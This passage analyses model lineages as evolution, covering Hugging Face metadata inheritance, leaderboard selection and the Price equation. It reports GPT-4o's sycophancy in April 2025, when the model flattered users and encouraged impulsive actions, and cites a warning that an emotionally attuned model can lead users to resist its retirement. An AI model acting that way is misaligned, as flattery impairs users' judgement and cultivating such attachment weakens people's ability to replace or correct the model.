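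The dataset has too many pairs of relatives to compare them all. A parent with 500 children accounts for 124,750 sibling pairs, and the whole dataset has about 120 million. So the researchers drew a random sample, choosing parents in proportion to the number of pairs they supply.

This sampling weights large families heavily. A parent with n children supplies n(n − 1)/2 pairs of siblings and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 sets of three siblings, so it has (n − 2)/3 times as many sets as pairs. The study reports 119,795,843 pairs and 193,010,561,824 sets, a ratio of about 1,611. A randomly drawn sibling pair therefore comes, on average, from a parent with about 4,800 fine-tuned children. Ten parents of that size would supply nearly all the pairs in the dataset, so the sibling results mostly describe what people do with a few very popular base models.

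### Why siblings can resemble each other more than their parent

Models from the same family were much more alike than models drawn at random, and resemblance generally fell with distance in the family tree. Surprisingly, two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. More generally, relatives in the same generation, such as siblings and cousins, were unusually similar. The one exception was that in some of the four-model trees, a parent and child were more alike than a pair of siblings.

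If mutation were random, we would expect the opposite. The table below compares each child model with its parent on five yes-or-no traits, such as whether a model's record lists more than one language. A 0 means the child matches the parent on that trait, and a 1 means it differs. Each child differs from the parent in one trait.

| How the children change | Parent | Child A | Child B | Each child matches the parent on | The children match each other on |
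|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 00000 | 10000 | 00100 | 4 of 5 traits | 3 of 5 traits |
| In the same direction | 00000 | 10000 | 10000 | 4 of 5 traits | 5 of 5 traits |

In the first row, the siblings are two changes apart, and each is one change from the parent. If each sibling changes one trait at random, both will change the same trait one time in five. On average, they share 3.4 traits with each other, still fewer than the four each shares with the parent.

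The same holds for any number of traits. If each trait flips with probability u, a child matches its parent on a share 1 − u of them. Siblings match on a trait when neither has flipped it or both have, so they agree on a share

(1 − u)² + u² = 1 − 2u(1 − u).

This is smaller than 1 − u whenever u is between 0 and ½. At u = 0.2, for example, a child matches its parent on 80 per cent of traits and its sibling on 68 per cent. The rule is close to a baseline used by population geneticists, which *What sets the critical genome length for sympatric speciation?* (2026) describes as the one-parent model. In that model, each individual copies a randomly chosen parent with occasional mutations.

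Now suppose some traits flip much more often than others. If two of ten traits flip in 90 per cent of children and the other eight in only 2.5 per cent, the average is still 20 per cent, so a child still matches its parent on 80 per cent of traits. But siblings now match 82 per cent of the time on each of the two volatile traits and 95 per cent of the time on each of the others, or 92.5 per cent overall, because the children tend to move away from the parent in the same direction.

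A high rate of change alone therefore can't explain the result. If children change independently, a trait makes siblings more similar to each other than to their parent only when more than half of the children change it, mostly to the same value. Overall, the licence label changes in only 15 per cent of cases and the task label in 23 per cent. Either these changes are concentrated in certain families, or other parts of the metadata produce much of the effect.

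Missing ancestors could also make two fine-tunes resemble each other more than their named parent, without any shared direction of change. Suppose their real parent is a grandchild of the model they name. With random changes at u = 0.2, the fine-tunes still match each other on 68 per cent of traits, but they match the named parent on only 61 per cent because three rounds of change separate each of them from that model. Such errors are possible because nobody checks which parent an uploader names, as Ogawa and colleagues point out. But two hidden generations would have to be common to explain the whole result, so shared direction is the more likely cause.

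### Which way the traits change

Laufer and colleagues next looked at individual traits. For each pair of labels, they checked which label more often changes into the other, then searched for the ordering of labels that fits as many of these directions as possible.

The most surprising result concerned licences, which set the terms on which others may use and modify a model. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost anything, while the licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models add conditions. Among 320,065 recorded inheritances, 14.98 per cent of children, or about 48,000, had a different licence from their parent. In the best ordering of the 20 most common licences, 132 of 140 typical directions of change and 84 per cent of all changes ran from an earlier licence to a later one. Gemma and Llama licences were mostly near the start, while permissive licences and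 those that require derivatives to keep the same terms were mostly towards the end. When children of Gemma-licensed models changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Gemma's licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on its terms.

The study's baseline for random changes is a fit of roughly 50 per cent. The real chance level is higher, because the researchers chose the ordering after seeing the data. For example, if there were three licences and a coin toss set the direction of change between each pair, the best ordering would fit all three directions in six of the eight possible outcomes and two of the three directions in the other two outcomes, an average of 92 per cent. Choosing the ordering afterwards raises the chance level much less with 20 licences, so a fit of 132 out of 140 is still good evidence that licences change mainly in one direction.

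Tasks changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes followed one ordering, from basic tasks such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this ordering mirrors the stages of building a machine-learning system. Task is also the trait in which purpose is easiest to see, since someone who needs a classifier has good reason to start from a general model, and few people need to turn a classifier into a general model.

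Base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, most often English. The study's counting method exaggerates the drift towards English because it records a change from every language the child drops to every language the child lists. If a parent lists eight languages including English and its child lists only English, the method records seven changes towards English, even though the parent already listed it.

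Model cards also shrank. Where parent and child both had one, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter and roughly half as long. About 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

### Labels that software writes

The researchers hypothesise that these trends reflect environmental pressure on developers. Demand for open models may outweigh the fear of breaking a licence, and a large market for English-language products may pull models towards English. The researchers acknowledge that changes to the Hugging Face site could affect the labels, and that the site gave every model from before March 2022 the same creation date, which may make old models look more alike.

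Training software poses a bigger problem, because it writes many of the labels. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* explains that many software libraries add metadata automatically when someone uploads a model. One version of Hugging Face's own training library adds the tag "generated_from_trainer" and fills several sections of the card with "More information needed". Two siblings made with it will share the tag and much of the text, while a parent that a company documented by hand will have neither. The library also looks up the parent's licence and copies it to the child if the developer has not chosen one. So software can account for some of the apparent heredity as well as some of the apparent mutation.

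Model cards made with a second tool, Unsloth, match the study's trends even more closely. MGHG's *test2*, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1, has almost no description, the language label "en" for English and an Apache 2.0 licence. A Llama fine-tune by saucam has the same two labels and nearly the same text, as does deveg's *day1-train-model*, which is based on Qwen. All three cards credit Unsloth with making training twice as fast. On the two Llama models, one template produces a permissive licence, an English label and a very short card, whether or not the developer wants them. Three examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that labels can converge without any change in what the models do.

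These labels spread horizontally, since sibling models get them from a tool rather than from their parent. Developers may choose Unsloth because it is fast, and the licence label comes with it.

The tag that names the parent may add to the effect, because two fine-tunes of one model share that tag and the parent cannot have it. The paper doesn't describe removing the tag before comparing records. In a family with thousands of members, the parent's name could easily be common enough to count as one of the terms.

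Site rules can also affect labels. In *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?*, a forum user reports that Hugging Face rejected an upload labelled "llama3.1" and returned a list of accepted licences that began with Apache 2.0. The study's data contain "llama3.1", however, so the site evidently accepted it for other uploads.

Some automatic labels are informative. For models built with its main library, Hugging Face infers the task label from a configuration file that describes the model's structure, unless the developer overrides the label. A change in the inferred label probably reflects a real change in the model.

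There is also evidence that licences become more permissive where model-card templates play no part. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed models into applications on GitHub. In 35.5 per cent of the steps from a model to an application, restrictive terms disappeared because the application had a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains of dependence and found 91,067 in which an item with an unknown licence led to one with a definite licence. Some people may prefer openness, while others may not check. RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026) notes that developers who put an Apache licence on a Llama derivative are trying to grant rights they do not have.

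To separate the effects of pressure from those of templates, researchers could compare siblings made with the same tool to siblings made with different tools. They could also track the labels on new models after a tool changes its default licence. If the labels change within weeks across unrelated families, the template is the cause. If developers override the new default, they probably care which licence their models have.

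### Weights and behaviour instead of labels

Horwitz and colleagues distinguish a model's traits, such as its accuracy or fairness, from metadata such as its licence and creation time. The complex-systems blogger manlius, writing about their map of models, adds that models with a common ancestor can come to behave differently, while unrelated models can become alike. So it matters whether siblings also resemble each other more than they resemble their parent in their weights or behaviour.

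The weights of fine-tuned models mostly vary as random mutation predicts. In a tree of 21 models, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the distance between two models' weights and the number of links separating them in the tree. Parents and children were closest, and siblings, which are two links apart, were further from each other.

Suppose fine-tuning moves two children the same distance r from their parent's weights, and let c be the cosine similarity of their movements. The distance between the children is r√(2(1 − c)), which is less than r only if c is greater than ½. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports values of c between 0.001 and 0.006 for most pairs of fine-tuning runs on different data, which puts siblings about 1.41 times as far from each other as from their parent. Two runs on different samples of the same text collection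 had a c of only 0.08, which gives a ratio of 1.36. Near-duplicate fine-tunes are an exception, but siblings' weights don't generally converge just because both developers fine-tuned with a purpose.

The purpose of fine-tuning shows more clearly in behaviour. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned six models that match images with text on eight tasks and recorded how each model's matches changed. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 when different models learned the same task, but only 0.23 when one model learned different tasks. The task therefore mattered more than the starting model. But because 0.23 is well below 0.5, siblings trained for different tasks will still behave more like their parent than like each other, if their changes are of similar size. Siblings trained for the same task may behave more like each other than like their parent.

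Directed variation is real, but the sibling result alone is weak evidence for it. The metadata show a strong common direction, but some of it comes from software defaults. Behaviour also changes in a common direction when developers pursue the same task, which is closer to what people usually mean by design.

The study compares the licences of parents and children, which would not show selection even if it measured the direction of change perfectly. It finds a drift towards permissive licences whenever children have more permissive licences than their parents. This could happen if every model had exactly one child, in which case there would be no selection, or even if selection favoured restrictive licences. The model with the most children in the dataset is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator whose licence restricts commercial use. Testing whether developers prefer to build on permissively licensed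 models would require comparing the number of derivatives of permissive and restrictive models that are otherwise equally useful.

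## Developer and user choice as selection

Selection happens when someone picks one model over another. Turtel treats using, copying and modifying a model as the same kind of choice, but only some of these choices produce a new model.

### Where people choose between models

Most choices between models happen at five points.

| Choice | Who chooses | On what information | What counts as reproduction |
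|---|---|---|---|
| Which training run to keep | A company's engineers | Internal test scores, testers' impressions, small trials with users | Engineers start the next version from the run's weights or reuse its recipe |
| Which model to release | The company's managers | The same results, plus safety checks and costs | None yet, but release lets outsiders build on the model |
| Which model to retire | The company's managers | Usage, running costs, complaints | None; retirement can prevent further derivatives |
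| Which model to build on | Outside developers | Test scores, size, licence, popularity, habit | A new derivative |
| Which model to pay for | Users and businesses | Price, experience, reputation | No copy of the weights; revenue and feedback may lead the company to reuse the recipe |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chose between versions of GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. Engineers tested many small training changes separately and combined the promising ones into a single candidate. OpenAI then put the candidate through automated tests, expert testing, safety checks and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and the company compared reactions. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year. Outsiders never see the rejected candidates, so public records leave out much of the selection.

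When OpenAI retires a closed model, it also shuts down the versions customers fine-tuned from it, so the whole family ends at once. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model, because people keep their own copies.

Subscriptions help pay for a model's successor, but the successor may not inherit the traits that attracted subscribers. A company could, for example, use the revenue from a charming model to train a dry one.

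### Breeders who do not plan a breed

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with farm animals and pigeons because his readers already knew that breeders can change animals by choosing which ones reproduce. He called this methodical selection when the breeder had a particular result in mind, and unconscious selection when people bred from their best animals with no plan to change the breed. Someone who wants a good pointer, for example, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, and over the centuries pointers change. Darwin also described two flocks of Leicester sheep that had come to look like different varieties, although their owners had bred both purely from Robert Bakewell's stock for more than fifty years.

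A company that trains ten candidate models and keeps the one that is best at mathematics is selecting methodically. A developer who needs a customer-service program usually takes the best model available and has no opinion about what the model family should become. Thousands of such decisions can still change the family through unconscious selection. This differs from blind selection because someone has a reason for each choice, though nobody may have wanted the overall result.

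To work out what such choices favour, we need a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Sober described a toy with several levels, each with smaller holes than the one above. A child puts in balls of different sizes and shakes the toy, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls all happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because a ball's size determines whether it gets through. A small red ball would also reach the bottom, and a large green one would get stuck.

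In the invented example of the programming model that apologises too much, developers select for programming ability, and the result is selection of apologetic models. To tell which property developers select for in a real population, researchers have to compare models that differ in only one property.

### Which models developers build on

Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models in *The ATOM Report*. They counted derivatives that named one of these models as their parent and had more than five downloads, excluding copies merely repackaged to run on people's own computers. Mistral's models accounted for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's for 44 per cent in August 2024. The share built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, when Meta's share had fallen to 11 per cent. Over roughly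 the same period, the share built on Chinese models rose from 10 to 70 per cent.

Downloads moved in the same direction. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller Chinese lead, based on 851,000 models of all types, including image generators. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American ones 15.8 per cent. More than half went to models from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups, which Lambert and Brand mostly didn't track. Longpre and colleagues also counted at most one download per user per day, to reduce the effect of software that repeatedly fetches the same model.

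The most downloaded developer in that year was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent of downloads. It mainly converts other developers' models into formats that are easier to run. Longpre and colleagues count such downloads in two ways, crediting either the repackager or the original developer. The choice matters a great deal for a study of selection, because a repackager's quantized copies can be extremely popular but have hardly any descendants.

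A model family's share of use can also differ widely from its share of new derivatives. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, gave Lambert and Brand a monthly list of its ten most-used open models. Meta's models had 37.4 per cent of this traffic in January 2025 and had disappeared from the list by August, but Meta's Llama models still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives. DeepSeek's share of the traffic reached 75.6 per cent in June 2025, but it had far fewer derivatives than Qwen.

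Researchers' choices are another measure of selection. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), 44 per cent of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Single-family papers are better evidence of preference than papers that compare many models, which may include Qwen only for completeness.

Developers and users clearly favour Qwen models, but it is less clear which traits they are selecting for. Small size is one possible trait. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six rival organisations combined, including OpenAI and Mistral. DeepSeek led among the very largest models. Qwen may have spread partly because Alibaba offers so many models that run on cheap hardware.

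Lambert and Brand have a measure that holds size and age constant. For a model m, t days after its release, they compute

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t),

where D is the model's downloads so far and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure that models in the same size class b had reached at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B scored 7.0 after a week and 4.1 after 60 days, so it did well even compared with other small models. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days. Size therefore explains only part of a model's success. The measure doesn't hold publicity, licence or ability constant, and it counts downloads, so it can't tell us which of these attracted the people who went on to make derivatives.

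### Choosing by public rankings

Developers can't test every model themselves, so many rely on public rankings. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)),

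where R is a model's score. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Arena had allowed some companies to test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Even if a company's versions are equally good, their measured scores differ by luck, and the highest will tend to be too high. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high.

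Companies usually test versions that differ, which raises the likely gain. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on Arena and made the models in these experiments.

Developers who choose by Arena score select for the ability to win Arena votes, which may differ from general ability. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on a test that closely resembles Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the extra data helped little on other tasks. Companies whose models appear most often on Arena also collect the most user prompts, which they can use in training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data.

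It is harder to show that rankings change what people build on. A Chinese open model first overtook American ones on Arena in December 2024, about eight months before Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people choose the best model by default. The timing fits this explanation, but Chinese companies were also releasing many more models. Meta's experience is evidence that rankings alone don't have a strong effect. Despite Meta's extensive private testing, Llama 4 did so badly that the company's share of OpenRouter traffic collapsed.

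### GPT-4o

GPT-4o is a useful case because users' preferences affected it at several points, and OpenAI has explained some of its decisions. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive reactions, then began withdrawing it on 28 April.

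Users' approval therefore had two separate effects. Thumbs-up votes changed the weights during training, whereas the A/B test compared finished models, and users preferred the sycophantic one. OpenAI then overruled this result and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to adjust its training to steer the model away from sycophancy. If the company had kept choosing models by short-term approval alone, the sycophancy would probably have stayed.

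On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored it for paying customers. The Diff's *What do LLMs Want?* argues that GPT-4o passed "the only test evolution offers" because people who had become attached to it kept it alive. But fitness also depends on reproduction, and a mule may live for forty years without having any offspring. To see whether the protest had an evolutionary effect, we have to look at the models that came next.

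When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that users had wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company made GPT-5.2 more conversational in January 2026, then made its tone more measured in February. In March it changed the tone of GPT-5.3, again citing user feedback.

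So users' preference for a trait probably did affect what OpenAI built, though this is the company's own account and it may have planned some of the changes anyway. Users influenced the company mainly by complaining. By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. If ChatGPT still had the 500 million weekly users it had the previous April, that would be about half a million people, enough to produce many complaints but a tiny share of the market. Engineers redesigned later models in response, and also made warmth a setting so that people with different tastes could use the same model.

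It is also unclear which property the protesters valued. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found emotional attachment in 402 (27 per cent). Other users complained that they had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculated that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. Some users may have wanted the model they were used to, whatever its personality, and a successor can't be familiar on the day it is released even if it keeps the old model's warmth.

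*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) casts doubt on the most common explanation, that GPT-4o's successors were less empathetic. Users called them cold and robotic, but a clinical comparison of the GPT generations concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, users either noticed a real difference but misnamed it, or what they missed had more to do with their own history with GPT-4o.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but business and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers who paid for direct access could use ChatGPT's continually updated version until 17 February. Wu notes that OpenAI never offered a permanent copy of that version's final state. Two versions from 2024 remain available until 14 January 2027. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI)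 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a supporter called on OpenAI in October 2026 to publish the weights, without the training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, anyone could make descendants of GPT-4o, which protest inside ChatGPT could not achieve.

### Do consumers choose as mates do?

In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen compared AI customers to animals choosing a mate. Some women may prefer "cads", men who sleep around. A cad may be a bad partner, but if his sons also sleep around, the woman may have more grandchildren, and her genes will spread. The preference can therefore persist among women even though it makes them worse off.

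Cowen sees no equivalent among consumers. Satisfied customers buy from the same company again, and their money helps produce more models like the one they bought, so companies have an incentive to make models useful and also sycophantic. But customers gain nothing from a model's descendants as such, so they have no hidden reason to prefer a model that treats them badly. Cowen concludes that consumer choice is relatively benign and worries more about armies, which may buy models that are good at killing and obey any order. The Diff makes a related distinction between businesses, which will choose models for measurable output, as farmers choose crops, and consumers, who will choose them more as people choose dogs.

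Cowen is right that the inheritance mechanism is missing. But a harmful trait can also spread if customers enjoy it and don't notice the harm, and sycophancy is one such trait. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the model more, although the experiments also showed that these answers could impair their judgement.

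More recent experiments suggest that this preference has a limit. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. About 200 people each discussed political topics with one version, and another 198 each used one for feedback on emails. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the most sycophantic one 9 per cent. The participants nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

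If companies chose between models on these ratings, they would reject a version that was more accurate but less agreeable, and would gain little from adding flattery. This would keep sycophancy near its present level instead of increasing it without limit. But with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference for flattery. The ordinary model was also already quite agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time on one test, perhaps because earlier training had rewarded approval.

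One case more closely resembles mate choice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The trait would then create the preference that protects it. Among animals, a preference and the trait it favours can become linked when offspring inherit both. With a language model, the link forms in the user and may not carry over to the next model, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.

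### When popularity feeds on itself

Some language models might become common without having any trait that people prefer. *Random Drift and Culture Change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes how this can happen. In each round of its model, each of N people either invents a new variant, with a small probability μ, or copies someone picked at random from the previous round. No variant is better than any other, but one with a hundred users is a hundred times as likely to be copied as one with a single user. A few variants become very common and most stay rare. Bentley and colleagues found the same pattern in first names, ancient pottery and technology patents.

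Population geneticists have a formula for how concentrated such a population becomes. In the long run, the chance that two randomly picked people have the same variant is about

F = 1 / (1 + 2Nμ).

With 1,000 people and one invention per 1,000 choices, F is one in three. Economists use the same quantity, the sum of the squared market shares, to measure concentration in an industry. Longpre and colleagues calculated it for downloads and found that concentration fell until about 2024 and rose again in 2025. Under the formula, neutral copying alone can produce high concentration, so high concentration doesn't prove that the leading models are better. Neutral copying has variation and heredity, but reproduction doesn't depend on the variants' properties, so any change is drift and not selection.

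Speed is a better test than concentration. If a variant has a share p, chance alone changes that share in one round by about

√(p(1 − p)/N).

Under neutral copying, if 1,000 developers chose a model each month, a family with half of all new derivatives would typically gain or lose 1.6 percentage points in a month and about 8 points over 25 months. Qwen gained 68 points in that time. Neutral copying would be unlikely to produce such a large change unless there were only about 50 independent choices a month, which could happen because many developers may follow the same few tutorials or use the same software. Still, chance copying is a poor explanation for Qwen's rise. Better models, a wider range of sizes, more frequent releases and more publicity could each explain it, and only some of these count as merit.

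Merit and popularity can also both influence what people choose. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by letting more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

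Showing people download counts made popular songs more popular and the results less predictable. Both effects were stronger when the songs were listed in order of popularity. One song ranked 26th among people who saw no counts, but first in one group that saw them and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most of the others could end up almost anywhere. For language models, we can't rerun 2024 to see whether Llama would have kept its lead.

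Researchers can, however, check whether the popular models are the best available. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families on mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. They compared only fine-tunes of the same base model, which cost the same to run. They defined a "hidden gem" as a model outside the top 1 per cent by downloads, inside the top 1 per cent by performance, and better than every popular model in its family. They found hidden gems in all four families.

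| Family | Model picked at random | Best official version | Best model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

The figures are average accuracy across all the tests, and some gains on single subjects were much larger. The best Llama fine-tune for mathematics scored 96 per cent, against 83.2 per cent for the official version. More than 90 per cent of the gems had no documentation of the skill they were best at, so developers could hardly have known about them.

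Kahana and colleagues reject the idea that people reliably find the best models. Their evidence is strong for Mistral and for mathematics, but the smallest gains may be luck. They tested each model on a sample of 2,500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, the same size as the overall gain for the larger Qwen family. The highest of several hundred scores is also likely to be an overestimate, as on Arena.

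The table also gives some reason to trust popularity. The official versions, which get most of the downloads, beat a randomly chosen relative by 11 to 18 points, and the best of them always ranks in the top quarter of its family. As in the music experiment, popular choices are usually good but often not the best. The comparison doesn't test whether developers were right to prefer Qwen to Llama, because each model was compared only with its own relatives.

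Estimates of how unequally downloads are spread across models depend heavily on how downloads are counted. Kahana and colleagues report that 0.0015 per cent of models, or about 30 out of two million, receive 95 per cent of downloads. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 2,875 models drawn from the weekly top 200 accounted for only about half of downloads. The periods differ, but part of the gap is probably due to programs that download the same model repeatedly, which can make it look more popular without anyone having chosen it again.

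Most people now start from the official release, and a fine-tune that nobody tests may leave no descendants, however good it is. Better information could make selection for ability stronger. Kahana and colleagues developed a search that gives every model the same few questions, drops most models early and uses the remaining questions to test the leaders. With an average of 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the best three or four models in a family.

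## Separating selection from redesign with the Price equation

A trait can spread through a population of models because developers more often build on models that have it, or because they add it to the models they build. Separating these causes takes some arithmetic, which the early arguments about AI evolution did not include. In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AI over humans, Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without one.

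Cowen wanted any such model to include the fact that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He also wanted it to include people's ability to set terms for AI systems, as employers do for workers whose effort they cannot fully observe. Economists call this a principal–agent problem and know a good deal about which contracts get good work from the agent. Cowen added that if AI systems shirked completely, people might stop investing in them, which would bring the argument back to selection.

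Hendrycks wrote that the Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, formally justifies each of Lewontin's conditions. The equation is useful for separating selection from redesign, but it is not enough on its own to predict where selection will lead.

### Deriving the equation

Let z be any measurable trait of a model, such as its sycophancy rate, the share of test questions on which it gives in to the user. Model i has the trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ derivatives, and its derivatives have an average trait value of zᵢ′. Write z̄ and w̄ for the averages of z and w over all the parents. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a derivation that comes down to three steps:

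1. A model that leaves twice as many derivatives as another counts twice as much in the next generation. The next generation's average is therefore the average of (wᵢ/w̄)zᵢ′ over the parents.
2. Write zᵢ′ as zᵢ + Δzᵢ, the parent's value plus the change from parent to derivative. The next generation's average is then the average of (wᵢ/w̄)zᵢ plus the average of (wᵢ/w̄)Δzᵢ.
3. Subtract the old average, z̄. Relative fitness, w/w̄, always averages 1, so the average of (wᵢ/w̄)zᵢ minus z̄ is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait.

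The result is

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)Δz],

where E means the average over all parents. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when models with more of the trait leave more derivatives. The other term is the average change between parent and derivative, in which parents with many derivatives count for more. For language models it can be called the redesign term.

Take an invented population of three equally common models, and suppose that fine-tuning lowers the sycophancy rate by 0.1 in every derivative.

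| Model | Sycophancy rate | Derivatives | Relative fitness | Derivatives' sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The selection term is [(−0.5)(−0.2) + (0)(0) + (0.5)(0.2)]/3 = 0.067 and the redesign term is −0.1, so the average should fall from 0.4 to 0.367. Counting the derivatives directly also gives (10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.5)/60 = 0.367.

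Developers prefer sycophantic models, and average sycophancy falls only because fine-tuning removes it faster than selection adds it. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that developers avoid such models. If developers stopped removing sycophancy, the average would start to rise.

The example also shows what Hendrycks meant about Lewontin's conditions. If the three models had the same sycophancy rate, or left equally many derivatives, the selection term would be zero. Heredity matters in a different way, because without it the redesign term cancels the effect of selection. If fine-tuning gave every derivative a rate of 0.3, whatever its parent's rate, the selection term would still be 0.067, but the redesign term would be −0.167. The average would fall by 0.1, the same as if all three models had left equally many derivatives.

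Frank points out that the Price equation holds even when someone assigns offspring to parents arbitrarily. It therefore doesn't require some similarity between one generation and the next, which Hendrycks described as its only requirement. So the fact that the equation applies to AI is no evidence that selection matters there.

The name "redesign" is slightly misleading, because the redesign term includes every difference between parents and derivatives, whatever caused it. It includes the shift towards permissive licences on Hugging Face, whether developers or their software changed the labels. It also includes the changes OpenAI made to later models after users complained about losing GPT-4o. Users' preferences prompted those changes, so people's preferences can shape a population through the redesign term as well as the selection term.

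### Two ways to divide the same change

The division between selection and redesign is less clear when fine-tuning affects some models more than others. Suppose developers fine-tune only the derivatives of model C to be less sycophantic, lowering their sycophancy rate by 0.2. Half of all derivatives come from C, so the redesign term is again −0.1 and the selection term is still 0.067.

Frank gives an alternative version of the equation,

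Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z′) + E[Δz],

which measures selection by the traits that derivatives end up with and averages the redesign over parents without weighting it by their derivatives. The same numbers now give 0.033 for selection and −0.067 for redesign. Both versions add up to a fall of 0.033, but selection looks half as strong in the second.

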